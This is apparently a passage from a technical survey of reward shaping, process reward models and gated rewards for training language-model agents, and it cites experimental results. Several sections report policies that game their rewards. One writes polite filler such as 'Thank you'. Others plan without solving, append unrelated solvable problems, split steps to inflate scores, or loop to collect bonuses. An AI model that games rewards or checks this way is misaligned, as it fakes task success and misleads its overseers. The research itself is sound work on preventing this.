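Behboudian and colleagues then proposed PIES, which leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns the value of following the advice separately and uses that value to bias its choice of actions, with a weight that falls to zero during training. In their small experiments, PIES sped up learning with good advice and still found the best policy with bad advice. However, they tuned how fast the weight fell and chose a slower decline for the good advice than for the bad. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't make that choice as well.

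The theorem also does not apply if the potential depends on the policy itself, because it compares policies by subtracting the same $\Phi(s_0)$ from each one's return. Suppose the shopping agent's potential is its own current chance of success. A policy that succeeds 60% of the time has an average outcome reward of 0.6 and a starting potential of 0.6, so its average return is 0. A policy that succeeds 10% of the time also has an average return of 0, so the return no longer distinguishes the two. Computing the potential from a frozen copy of the policy avoids this, because every policy then has the same starting potential. IGPO's reward for searches, which did poorly in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, also depends on the model's own probabilities, so the theorem does not cover it.

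### An unchanged best policy can still be hard to find

The theorem is about which policy is best and does not guarantee that training will find it. Molinghen and Lenaerts's agents learned much faster with a reward of this form for crossing lasers. In other experiments, however, the cancellation that keeps potential-based rewards from changing the best policy also removed useful information.

Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint (2021), in *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks*, illustrate this with an agent that must move right and then grab a flag. The flag's position has a potential of 0.5. The agent has tried moving right once and left once, but has never grabbed the flag. It earned a reward for arriving at the flag, but the estimated penalty for moving away again cancels that reward exactly. The Q-values at the starting position therefore don't show which direction is better.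 If the agent instead earned 0.5 each time it was at the flag, the Q-value for moving right would be higher.

They also compared the two kinds of reward on a simulated robot that had to push a box across a table, guided by an approximate plan. With a direct reward for following the plan, some of the 40 agents succeeded consistently after about 300 attempts. With potential-based rewards or no extra rewards, none succeeded consistently within 1,500 attempts.

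The direct reward has a weaker guarantee. The best policy eventually reaches and stays in the states where the original best policy ends up, but it may take a different route. This requires a reward of 1 for every step spent at the goal, a smaller reward for every step elsewhere, and a discount factor close enough to 1. The guarantee wouldn't protect the shopping agent, because a correct order ends the attempt and stops the rewards, while an agent that loops can keep collecting them.

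Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, found a similar trade-off in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which points are so rare that agents usually need a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places. Subtracting the whole bonus at the end of the attempt can keep it from changing the best policy, but the subtraction must grow to make up for discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first of 1,000 steps requires a penalty of about 23,000 on the last. Agents trained this way never scored a point, though Forbes and colleagues ran each version only once. Subtracting each bonus one step after the agent received it worked better, but still scored significantly worse than the plain bonus. An adaptation of PIES did well at first, then lost performance as the bonus faded and never recovered.

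Forbes and colleagues' method, ADOPS, changes the bonus only where the bonus would alter which actions are worth taking. If an action is worse than the policy's average in game points, the method lowers the bonus enough to keep the action worse in total. If the action is at least as good as the average, the method raises the bonus where necessary. This preserves the best policy without requiring the bonuses to cancel. A version that phased in these corrections during training beat the plain bonus ($p = 0.038$).

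ADOPS is consistent with Ng and colleagues' result because it uses knowledge of the environment, in this case estimates of how many points each action will bring. The ADOPS proof assumes that these estimates are accurate and that training settles on a stable policy. The estimates are poor early in training, when an agent has rarely scored, so the best version phased in its corrections.

### Choosing a potential

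The theorem doesn't help in choosing a potential, since every potential preserves the best policy. Müller and Kudenko showed that even a perfect potential can fail to help the agent learn. In a 25-by-25 grid, they set the potential of each square to its true value under the best policy. The best actions then earned zero, and all others earned less. The agent learned quickly when its Q-values started at 0, but did not learn the route within 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or at −1. When they start at 1, every untried action looks better than the right one, so the agent has to try them all. When they start at −1, a wrong action can look good as soon as the agent has tried it.

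Their remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones, chosen to match the initial Q-values and the usual reward per step. In a second grid experiment, with a reward only at the goal, just the matching constant let the agent learn the best route within 250,000 steps. When each step instead gave a reward of -1, some runs with the matching constant learned very quickly, but others got stuck. The constant had made the potentials strongly negative, so their jump to zero at the end of an attempt produced a large reward, even when the attempt had only run out of time.

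Discounting can penalize small steps forward when the potential rises gradually. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a current potential of 0.5, any step that raises the potential by less than about 0.005 earns a negative reward, although the total over the whole attempt is still correct.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) found that a simulated humanoid robot learned only marginally faster with potential-based rewards than with ordinary extra rewards. But the potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to how the designer scaled them, which matters because designers often set the scale by trial and error.

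In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) used a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to create the potential. They gave the model a short description of a robot's task and pairs of images from the robot's attempts, and it judged which image in each pair showed more progress. A second network then learned a potential from these judgements. They kept the potential below 0.9 so that reaching the goal, worth 1, would always earn a positive reward.

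The judgements were often wrong. Across seven tasks, the share that matched the correct ordering ranged from 48% to 75%. Always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5%. The potential still improved average results over the plain outcome reward on all seven tasks, though only slightly on the two where the judgements were no better than chance. Müller and Kudenko also tested an existing method that adds a reward learned from such judgements directly to the outcome reward. It did about as well as the potential on two of the five main tasks but interfered with learning on the other three. This supports the theorem's practical value, since mistakes in a directly added reward can change the best policy, and using a potential limits their effect mainly to slower learning.

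In another test, on opening a door, Müller and Kudenko controlled the accuracy of the judgements. Agents still learned the task when every judgement was wrong, and eventually did better than agents with only the outcome reward. So the potential must have helped partly by making the agents explore more, and not only by guiding them towards the goal. Better guidance began to produce clear gains at about 60% accuracy.

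### Bonuses that language models write

Language models can also write reward code, usually as bonuses that are not differences of potentials. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, write such bonuses for agents in grid worlds. In one task, DoorKey, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, much like the bicycle rider of 1998, and succeeded only about 5% of the time. A bonus based on a potential that depends on the agent's position and direction would have given no net reward for a full circle.

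The researchers also tried a revision procedure. They trained an agent briefly, gave the model the results with warnings about likely faults, such as high reward with little success, and asked for a better function. The table shows average success rates over ten runs:

| Task | No extra reward | Model's first version | Model's revised version | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8×8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
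| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On the first two tasks, where agents rarely succeeded without help, bonuses without any guarantee helped a great deal. On LavaGap and FourRooms, where agents already succeeded fairly often, every kind of bonus, including those written by people, lowered the average.

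The gains from revision are less certain than they appear in the table, because the revision prompts also contained general advice that the first prompts lacked. When Wang and colleagues included the same advice in both sets of prompts and tested three language models on two tasks, none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The first version's success was also hard to predict. In a separate analysis of DoorKey, they attributed an estimated 96% of the variation in success to which reward function the model had written, and almost none to chance in the agent's training.

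None of the experiment's conditions used potential-based rewards, so it is unclear how much of the gain on the hard tasks would have remained with them. Such rewards would have kept the agent from gaining reward by walking in circles. But some of the generated functions failed because the model made errors about the environment, such as confusing the codes for different actions. A potential with the same errors would leave the best policy unchanged but give the agent little help in finding it.

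## The case for rewarding good steps

Potential-based shaping keeps a bad estimate of progress from changing the best policy, but someone still has to supply the estimate. Advocates of process rewards would get it from a process reward model, the kind of learned step scorer that DeepSeek tried and dropped. These advocates disagree about whether the model should score a step for being correct, as when a line of algebra follows from the one before, or for making success more likely. Restating a problem is correct but doesn't bring the answer closer, and a wrong guess can help if checking it points to the right method.

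Under either definition, the hope is that step scores can identify the step that ruined an attempt. Jia and colleagues point out that step scores can also penalise a mistake in an attempt that still reaches the right answer.

### Step labels from people

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school problems. They trained one version of a 70-billion-parameter language model only on whether its final answers were right, and another to imitate human solutions. When they took the most common of 96 sampled answers, the two versions had similar error rates, 23.5% and 22.3%. When a learned scorer helped choose the answer, the error rates were 16.6% and 14.8%.

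The models differed more in their reasoning. Among solutions with right answers, human graders found mistakes in 12.4% of those from the outcome-trained model and 3.8% of those from a model trained with a process reward model. These figures are imprecise because the graders often disagreed. The 12.4% would fall to 2.1% if it counted only mistakes that both graders found, and rise to 22.8% if it counted any that either found.

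Uesato and colleagues also found that a scorer could judge steps well without step labels. They trained it to predict only whether the final answer would be right, yet its scores agreed more closely with human judgements of the steps than with the answer labels it had learned from. Using this scorer as the reward in training cut the rate of flawed reasoning to 5.5%, though the effect may be specific to this set of problems.

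In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) collected far more human feedback. Labellers marked 800,000 steps, from 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems, as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers then trained a scorer based on GPT-4 to predict the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. A solution with ten steps at 0.95 each scores about 0.60, but if one step drops to 0.1, the score falls to about 0.06.

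For each test problem, the researchers sampled up to 1,860 solutions and submitted the one with the highest score from the step scorer. This solved 78.2% of 500 problems, more than majority voting or a scorer trained on final answers. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples per question, the step scorer's choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained scorer and 61.3% for majority voting.

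The two scorers had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller comparison, using the large step scorer to label the same solutions for both. Step labels gave better results at every dataset size. However, the team deliberately did no reinforcement learning. Choosing among a fixed model's solutions is a less demanding test of a scorer than training, which keeps shifting the policy towards whatever the scorer overrates.

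### Step labels from sampled continuations

Because human labels are expensive, *Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaces them with sampling. It cuts a solution off after each step, has a model finish it eight times, and labels the step as having potential if any of the eight completions reaches the right answer.

*Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) applies the procedure, with ten continuations, to a problem that asks for $3x$, $2y$ and their sum, where $x$ is 51,290 and $y$ is 90,718. The model's first line gives $3x$ as 153,770, which is 100 too low. Continuations that keep this value cannot reach the right total, so the line should score badly. The last line adds the two numbers correctly but would also score badly because the total is wrong. Sampled continuations therefore measure the chance of success from a given point, not whether the latest step was correct.

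*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single agent action is not clear-cut and has to be estimated from eventual outcomes, so there may be no other way to reward an agent's steps. When the shopping agent opens a product page, for instance, the action is neither right nor wrong in itself.

### Progress under a separate prover

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) report in *Rewarding Progress* that process reward models trained on automatic labels had so far improved reinforcement learning by only 1 to 2% over outcome reward models. They argue that the scores were a poor measure of each step because the chance of success after a step depends partly on how well the attempt was already going. A step that lowers a promising attempt's chance by 0.05 can outscore a step that raises a poor attempt's chance by 0.20.

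Setlur and colleagues reward progress instead, which they define as the change in the chance of success:

$$A^{\mu}(s,a) = Q^{\mu}(s,a) - V^{\mu}(s)$$

Here $V^{\mu}(s)$ is the chance of reaching the right answer from the partial solution $s$, and $Q^{\mu}(s,a)$ is the chance after adding step $a$. The prover $\mu$ is the policy that tries to finish the solution from each point. Training combines the outcome with progress, so each step's effective reward is $Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\alpha A^{\mu}(s,a)$, where $\pi$ is the policy being trained and $\alpha$ is a weight.

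If the policy in training were its own prover, adding its progress to the reward would make the update larger without changing its direction. The outcome reward already makes a step more likely when the policy does better after that step than it does on average from the same point.

Very strong and very weak provers don't help. A very strong prover can recover from almost any step, and a very weak one almost always fails, so in both cases nearly every step shows zero progress. Policies rewarded for a strong prover's chance of success, instead of the change in that chance after each step, learned only to rephrase the question. The prover could solve the problem after any harmless step, so restating the question earned nearly full reward.

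We can turn the policy into a useful prover by giving it $K$ tries and counting any success. If one try succeeds with probability $p$, then at least one of $K$ independent tries succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. The table shows how well such provers separate a better step from a worse one on a hard problem and an easier one.

| Chance of success after the better and worse step | Difference with 1 try | With 4 tries | With 32 tries |
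|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 0.70 and 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | almost 0 |

A few extra tries make differences between steps clearer when the policy is weak but obscure them when it is already good. In tests that used the scores to guide a search for solutions, four tries generally worked best. Setlur and colleagues prove that improvement depends on how strongly the prover's scores distinguish between the policy's steps, provided that those scores do not conflict too much with the policy's own chances of success. A prover weaker than the policy can meet both conditions. In reinforcement learning, a 2-billion-parameter prover worked best even for a 9-billion-parameter policy.

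With these rewards, two Gemma models gained over 7 percentage points more accuracy on competition mathematics than with a learned outcome reward, and learned about six times as fast. The policies produced more varied solutions. When combined with search, they solved problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

Under a fixed prover, a step's progress is the change in the prover's chance of success, which serves as a potential. Over a whole attempt, these changes add up to the outcome, 1 or 0, minus the prover's chance of success at the start. An algorithm that credits each step with all later rewards would therefore, on average, learn nothing from the progress rewards beyond what it learns from the outcome reward. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step only with its own progress, which provides extra guidance but gives up the guarantee that the best policy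 stays the same. A step can lose credit because the prover continues badly from it, even if the trained policy could make good use of it.

Later work measures progress without a separate prover. *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (2026) probes the model's confidence and correctness partway through a solution. It uses the results to discourage the model from checking needlessly or abandoning a right answer for a wrong one. The probe requires answers in a structured form, so it does not yet work for free-form text.

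### Splitting the final reward among the steps

Wang, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *SPA-RL*, fit step scores directly to the outcome. They ran an agent ten times on each training task and recorded the final reward $R$ of every attempt. A network then learned to give each step a contribution $\hat c_t$ so that the contributions add up to the final reward, by minimising

$$\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{n}\hat c_t - R\Big)^2$$

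averaged over the attempts. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, traces the idea to RUDDER, a 2019 method for dividing an attempt's return among its steps.

The total reward for a single attempt can be split among its steps in infinitely many ways. The network has to narrow these down by fitting many attempts at once, since a useless step will appear in failures as well as successes. The proof by Jia and colleagues relies on the same effect, but they showed that it weakens when every history is different. This applies here because the network scores each step given the full history.

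During training, each step earns its contribution plus 0.5 if the environment could execute the action. On 134 unfamiliar tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, the agent succeeded 79.1% of the time. PPO with only the final reward reached 73.9%, or seven fewer tasks, and the best competing methods reached 75.4%, or five fewer. Without either the contributions or the execution bonus, the agent completed two fewer tasks, a difference too small to show how much each one matters. More frequent rewards were not enough by themselves, since giving steps random rewards or equal shares of the final reward did no better than plain PPO.

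Wang and colleagues argue that the contributions leave the training objective unchanged because they add up to the final reward. This holds only to the extent that the network's predictions are accurate, and it does not cover the execution bonus. Ignoring discounting, an agent that finishes a task in eight valid actions earns about 5, with 1 from the final reward and 4 from the bonus. An agent that wanders through twenty valid actions and fails earns about 10, all from the bonus. Wang and colleagues' agent began by imitating experts and then had only one epoch of reinforcement learning, which may be why it did not learn to wander.

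*T2SPO* (2026) estimates progress by comparison with stored successes, using a pretrained predictor that needs no further training. It reports higher success than GRPO on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

### Why adding up step scores failed

Learned step scores have often failed in training, as DeepSeek feared. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues and studied how policies exploited it. They attribute much of the problem to how reinforcement learning combines the scores. Methods that use a scorer to choose among finished solutions usually rate each solution by its lowest step score, whereas reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones.

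In the following invented example, a solution starts with two well-scored planning steps and then makes a mistake.

| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans the solution | 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.6 |
| Explains the method | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Makes an algebra mistake | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| States the answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Adding the scores, before any baseline is applied, rewards planning and penalises the attempt to carry out the plan. The policy in the experiment learned to plan without solving anything. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

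Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. If step $w$ has the lowest score, the credit of step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t \le w\\ 0 & t > w\end{cases}$$

where $r_t$ is the score of step $t$. A policy can no longer make up for a mistake by adding steps that score well. With this change, training on step scores alone reached an average of 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on verified answers, and needed about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks.

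The minimum removed one exploit but not others. In one version, the algorithm subtracted an average score for every step, so of two responses with the same total score, the one with more steps lost more. The policy learned to write its whole solution as a single step, which left no individual steps to score.

In another case, the policy replied "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or gave no answer. The scorer reads from left to right and scores each step using only the text up to that point. A polite remark contains no mistake, so it scored well even without a solution after it. Using the minimum step score as the reward doesn't prevent this, because adding a real solution could only lower the minimum. This exploit appeared at around step 270 in the main run, and some form of reward hacking appeared in every run that relied only on the scorer.

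Combining step scores with verified answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable. This combination ties reward to success more loosely than a correctness gate would, because the step scores still count when the answer is wrong. It averaged 53.3%, five points more than verified answers alone, but the lead falls to 0.6 points without one benchmark, where it scored 82.5% against 60.0%. On two other models, the combination led by 3.8 and 2.7 points.

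### Extra steps, single steps and borrowed problems

Some later scorers write out their reasoning before judging a step. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained such a scorer without human labels or reference answers. A language model checked each solution sixteen times, and a majority vote determined whether each step was labeled correct.

The researchers first rewarded the policy only for the scorer's final verdict on the solution. Without strict formatting rules, the policy learned to follow its failed solution with an unrelated problem that it could solve. The scorer gave full marks for the second problem, and accuracy on the tests fell to nearly zero. Once the rules allowed only one answer and nothing after it, the policy averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on reference answers.

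Adding explicit step scores created new exploits. One reward gave 60% of its weight to the verdict and 40% to the share of steps marked correct:

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

where $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct and $y$ is the verdict, 1 or 0. A solution with eight correct steps and two wrong ones earns 0.32 from the first term. Splitting the correct work into 28 steps raises this to 0.37 although the mistakes remain. The policy did learn to split simple arithmetic into many small steps. One problem took it 19 steps early in training and 39 later on. This was the least accurate of the four reward designs in the comparison.

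Another design gave each correct step in an $n$-step solution a reward of $1/n$, so that long solutions would not earn more in total. The policy then wrote its whole solution as a single step, which earned the full reward of 1 whenever the scorer approved its opening part. Both rewards depended on the number of steps, which the policy controls by choosing where to divide its solution.

The most accurate design used the step scores only to cancel rewards for wrong steps in accepted solutions and penalties for correct steps in rejected ones. It averaged 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the accept-or-reject verdict alone. Even with this design, solutions kept getting longer unless Rahman and colleagues penalised extra steps, because the scorer missed most mistakes in long solutions.

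### Credit for retrieved evidence

Search agents allow a firmer test of step rewards, since a program can check whether a search returned a passage that the question requires. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, built 14,000 training questions by linking facts from Wikipedia. For each question they recorded the subquestions, the passages that answer them, and which subquestions depend on others. From these records they computed three measures of what an agent has found so far:

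- Evidence coverage is the share of subquestions for which the agent has retrieved all the supporting passages.
- Dependency-constrained coverage counts a subquestion only if the subquestions it depends on also count.
- Answer match is 1 once any retrieved document contains the final answer, and 0 until then.

To answer one question, the agent must identify Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174, then the monarch's father, then the father's dynasty. One agent's first search found passages for the monarch and the dynasty, but none linking the monarch to his father. Its evidence coverage was therefore 2/3, but its dependency-constrained coverage was only 1/3.

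Each search earns credit only for raising the measure above its previous highest value:

$$e_t = \max\Big(0,\ \phi(t)-\max_{u<t}\phi(u)\Big)$$

where $\phi(t)$ is the measure after search $t$. Retrieving the same passage again earns nothing, which rules out loops like the one in the shopping example.

Huang and colleagues tried two ways of using this credit with GRPO. The simpler one adds 0.25 times the total credit to the outcome reward, which measures how many words the agent's answer shares with the reference answer. Every token the agent wrote, including those in useless searches, then receives the same advantage.

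The local version leaves the outcome advantage $A^{\text{out}}$ as it is. It compares each search with the searches made at the same point in other attempts at the question, and adds the result only to the tokens of that query:

$$A^{\text{local}} = A^{\text{out}} + \lambda\,\frac{L}{|Q|}\,\ell$$

Here $\ell$ is the search's credit after group normalisation, $L$ is the length of the whole tool call in tokens, $|Q|$ is the length of the query and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A search that finds less than the others can thus lose credit even when the attempt succeeds.

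The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model under each condition and tested it on 3,197 questions from seven datasets. Training on the outcome alone gave an average F1 score, the same measure of word overlap, of 51.25. The other averages were:

| Measure | Bonus on the whole attempt | Credit on the search that earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 |
| Dependency-constrained coverage | 52.82 | 52.96 |
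| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 |

All six versions beat outcome-only training. Local evidence coverage beat it on all seven datasets, with a gain of 4.8 points on questions that require several facts and 1.2 points on simpler ones.

The differences between the measures are harder to interpret. Dependencies changed the coverage score in only about 4% of the 7,680 training attempts examined, yet local training results with and without them differed by 1.4 points. Small changes in credit can compound during training, but part of this gap may be chance. The local gain of 3.1 points for evidence coverage is larger, but it comes from one model and one search engine, and the researchers had used the test sets to inform decisions during development.

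A permutation control provides stronger evidence that it matters which search gets the credit. The researchers shuffled the local credits across attempts, among searches at the same point, so the total credit stayed the same but each search's credit no longer matched what it had found. The average fell from 54.34 to 52.22 for evidence coverage and from 53.51 to 50.39 for answer match, which is below outcome-only training.

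They also tested whether local credit helps mainly when all attempts in a group receive the same outcome reward. Crediting evidence coverage only in those groups gave an average of 52.07. Crediting it only in the other groups gave 54.02, almost the full benefit. Each restriction also reduced the total amount of credit, so the comparison is not exact. Still, most of the gain seems to have come from identifying useful searches in groups where some attempts already did better than others, rather than from helping groups where every attempt failed.

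On 1,200 separate questions, local credit raised average coverage from 27.5% to 32.0% with hardly any more searches. Agents with the same coverage gave answers of similar quality regardless of how they were trained, so the agent learned to find more evidence but apparently not to use it better.

Before training with the whole-attempt bonus, Huang and colleagues checked how often it would reverse the order of two attempts ranked by outcome score. They recalculated the rewards for 3,840 saved attempts, in groups of five. Among 2,617 pairs with different outcome scores, the bonus at a weight of 0.25 reversed the order of 0.57% when it used dependency-constrained coverage and 1.49% when it used answer match. Raising the weight to 1 increased these rates to 1.99% and 3.90%.

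The check helped in choosing a weight but did not predict which measure would work better. Answer match reversed more than twice as many pairs as the other measure, yet the two bonuses led to nearly equal final scores. The saved attempts also came from policies trained with local credit, mostly in short runs, so they could not show how a policy would behave after long training on the bonus itself.

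### Why earlier retrieval rewards did not help

Jin and colleagues found little or no benefit from rewarding retrieval. Like Huang and colleagues, they checked whether the retrieved text contained the reference answer, but they gave the bonus only to failed attempts. Huang and colleagues give it to successful attempts too, and their outcome reward gives partial credit for an incomplete answer.

Crediting the right search explains at most part of the difference, because the answer-match bonus on the whole attempt, the condition most like Jin and colleagues' design, still gained 1.4 points. The models, training questions and document collections also differed, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time. IGPO also credited individual searches but did poorly in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. It relied on the model's own probabilities, whereas evidence coverage compares the search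 results with known passages.

Measuring coverage requires a list of those passages. Huang and colleagues could record one because they built the questions themselves, but even their list included passages an agent doesn't always need. In one example, a single passage identified a historian and named the university where he taught, which was the answer. Coverage was only one half until the agent also retrieved a second passage that named the same university.

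## Keep hand-written rules subordinate to success

Some designers keep hand-written rewards but require that no failed attempt receive more reward than a successful one. A rule that rewards searching or passing a check may then do only limited damage, even if it tracks success poorly. Designers must combine the parts of the reward carefully, but they don't need a potential function or a learned scorer.

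### Adding, gating and bounding

Let $y$ be 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $n$ be whatever a rule counts, such as the number of times the shopping agent adds a mouse to its cart. A designer can add the rule's reward to the outcome reward, multiply it by a correctness gate, or bound it so that failures never reach the reward for success:

$$R_{\text{add}} = y + 0.1n \qquad R_{\text{gate}} = y\,(1 + 0.1n) \qquad R_{\text{bound}} = y + \frac{n}{n+10}$$

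| What the agent does | Added | Gated | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a mouse once and orders it | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| Adds and removes it twenty times, never orders | 2.0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Adds it once, then stops | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Never reaches the cart | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loops twenty times, adds it again and orders | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.68 |

When the rewards are added together, the looping failure scores higher than the direct purchase. *GDEPO* (2026) shows more generally that a correct attempt can get a negative advantage when other rewards are added to the correctness reward. The gate gives every failure a reward of zero. The bounded term approaches 1 without reaching it, so every failure scores below 1 and every success scores at least 1, but failures can still get different scores.

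Adding a rule-based reward to the success reward still ranks every success above every failure if the rule-based part always varies by less than the success reward, as when the cart bonus is given only once. *My FAULT* (2026) limits penalties in the same way, capping an attempt's total penalty at a fraction $\eta < 1$ of the gap between the rewards for success and failure. If those rewards are 1 and 0 and $\eta$ is 0.4, a success still scores at least 0.6 and a failure at most 0. The paper's proof does not cover the method's other reward terms.

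The last row of the table shows that, even with gating and bounding, looping before an order still earns a higher reward than ordering directly. In a group with two purchases made after looping, one direct purchase and one failure, the gated rewards average 1.825, so the direct purchase gets a negative advantage even though it succeeded.

### A run in which reward rose and accuracy fell

Verma's (2026) book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* describes training a 4-billion-parameter search agent with a reward that summed five terms. The agent earned reward for its answer's F1 score and for grounding, which measures how much of the answer appears in the retrieved passages. It lost reward for making many searches, repeating queries and writing malformed tool calls.

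By step 1,000 the training score had risen to about 0.50 and grounding was about 88%, but exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent was making about one search per question. An agent that searches once and copies its answer from the results collects the grounding reward and avoids most of the penalties, whether or not the answer is right. Training collapsed at around step 1,302. Verma suspected that the maximum response length was cutting responses short and doubled it, but training had collapsed again by step 1,416.

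The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain. Many of the project's early tests used about 36 questions per dataset, which leaves a margin of error of about 16 points either way on each. But a drop is consistent with the reward formula, since four of its five parts rewarded or penalized the agent regardless of whether its answer was right.

Verma then gated those four parts:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,(g - c)$$

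where $g$ is the grounding reward, $c$ is the sum of the penalties and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The multiplier $F_1\,\sigma(F_1)$ is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 score of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma prefers this smooth gate to an all-or-nothing one partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. That is a weak reason, because PPO and GRPO never differentiate the reward. The better reason is that an almost right answer still earns something for good behaviour.

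The smooth gate only partly preserves the ranking of answers by correctness. A half-right answer with $g - c = 1$ earns a reward of 0.81, while a perfect answer with $g - c = -0.5$ earns 0.63.

In Verma's comparisons, the ungated sum did worse than the gated reward, but training on F1 alone also failed. The F1-only agent spammed tool calls, and its training collapsed before Verma stopped it at around step 600. So the extra reward terms seem to have been worth keeping, at least in this setup.

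### Gates compared with no gates

In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they trained a model to judge which of two long answers is better. The model could search Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature before deciding. A right judgement earned a reward of 1, plus up to 0.5 for choosing suitable tools, and a wrong judgement earned nothing.

With the outcome reward alone, the model searched little, writing shorter responses and avoiding its tools, and it judged less accurately. Guessing is rewarded unusually often here, because a guess between two answers is right half the time.

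When Hu and colleagues removed the gate from the tool reward, the model searched too much, both during and after training. The ungated reward ranged from −0.5 to 1.5, so a right judgement with the worst tool use earned 0.5, the same as a wrong judgement with the best tool use. Their evidence is a training curve and a description of the model's behaviour, so it is unclear how removing the gate affected accuracy. Doubling the weight of the gated tool reward did not significantly change average accuracy (89.6% and 86.9%).

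Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, compared different gates on mathematics problems with three linked parts. The model had to prove the last part, and during training it saw solutions to the first two as hints. A language model judged whether the proof was correct ($c = 1$ or 0) and rated the reasoning with a score $p$ from 1 to 5. The reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} 0.6 + 0.4\,\min(1,\,p/4) & \text{if } c = 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } c = 0 \end{cases}$$

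A correct proof therefore earns between 0.7 and 1. With a soft gate, wrong proofs could earn some reward for their reasoning, and with no gate, the reward was the sum of the two parts.

| Gate | Accuracy | Wrong responses with a reasoning score of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 45.65% | 0.0% |
| Soft | 41.30% | 18.7% |
| None | 39.13% | 34.2% |

Tu and colleagues treat the last column as the rate of reward hacking. A model can imitate a proof by copying the claim it was asked to prove and adding invalid steps, and without a gate it earns reward for doing so.

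The order of the results supports gating, but the evidence is limited. The test set had only 46 problems, so the hard gate's lead amounts to two problems over the soft gate and three over no gate. Changing the two constants in the reward, 0.6 and 4, moved accuracy between 39.37% and 45.65%, about as much as removing the gate did. Tu and colleagues told the judge never to give a wrong proof more than 3, so the hacking rate counts responses that scored that maximum. They describe the rate as false training signal, which a hard gate removes by definition, so the hard gate's rate of zero does not by itself show that the model stopped writing plausible wrong proofs.

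A gate also doesn't ensure that a more successful policy gets a higher average reward. *StructReward* (2026), a method for models that reason about images and text, gives 0.10 for correct formatting, 0.25 for a right answer and, only if the answer is right, up to 0.75 for steps that match a reference solution. Ignoring a small consistency bonus, a well-formatted model that is always right but never matches the reference steps averages 0.35. One that is right only 40% of the time, but matches every step when it is, averages 0.50. Training would therefore favour the less accurate model, even though no wrong answer scores higher than a right one.

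Keeping the gated part small limits this. *SCOPE* (2026) gives successful attempts a bonus for being shorter than the other successes in their group. Each bonus is a fraction of a fixed weight, and the bonuses in a group always average half that weight. The agent can't increase this bonus by repeating an action, and in the shopping example the bonus would favour the direct purchase over the looping one.

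### When every attempt fails

The main objection to a hard gate is that it gives no reward when every attempt fails, which is the problem intermediate rewards were meant to solve. Tu and colleagues compared attempts in groups of two. One of their models initially solved 17.9% of the problems without hints, and at that rate both attempts would fail in at least 67% of its groups. The hints helped partly because they made correct proofs more common during training.

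A warm start can help in the same way. In *Terminal-RSI*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They first had the model imitate verified solutions based on its own successful attempts. After 20 steps of reinforcement learning from that start, it solved 16.67% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of such agents. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the original model had produced no successes after the same number of steps. The direct run followed an older protocol, so the gap only roughly measures what the warm start added.

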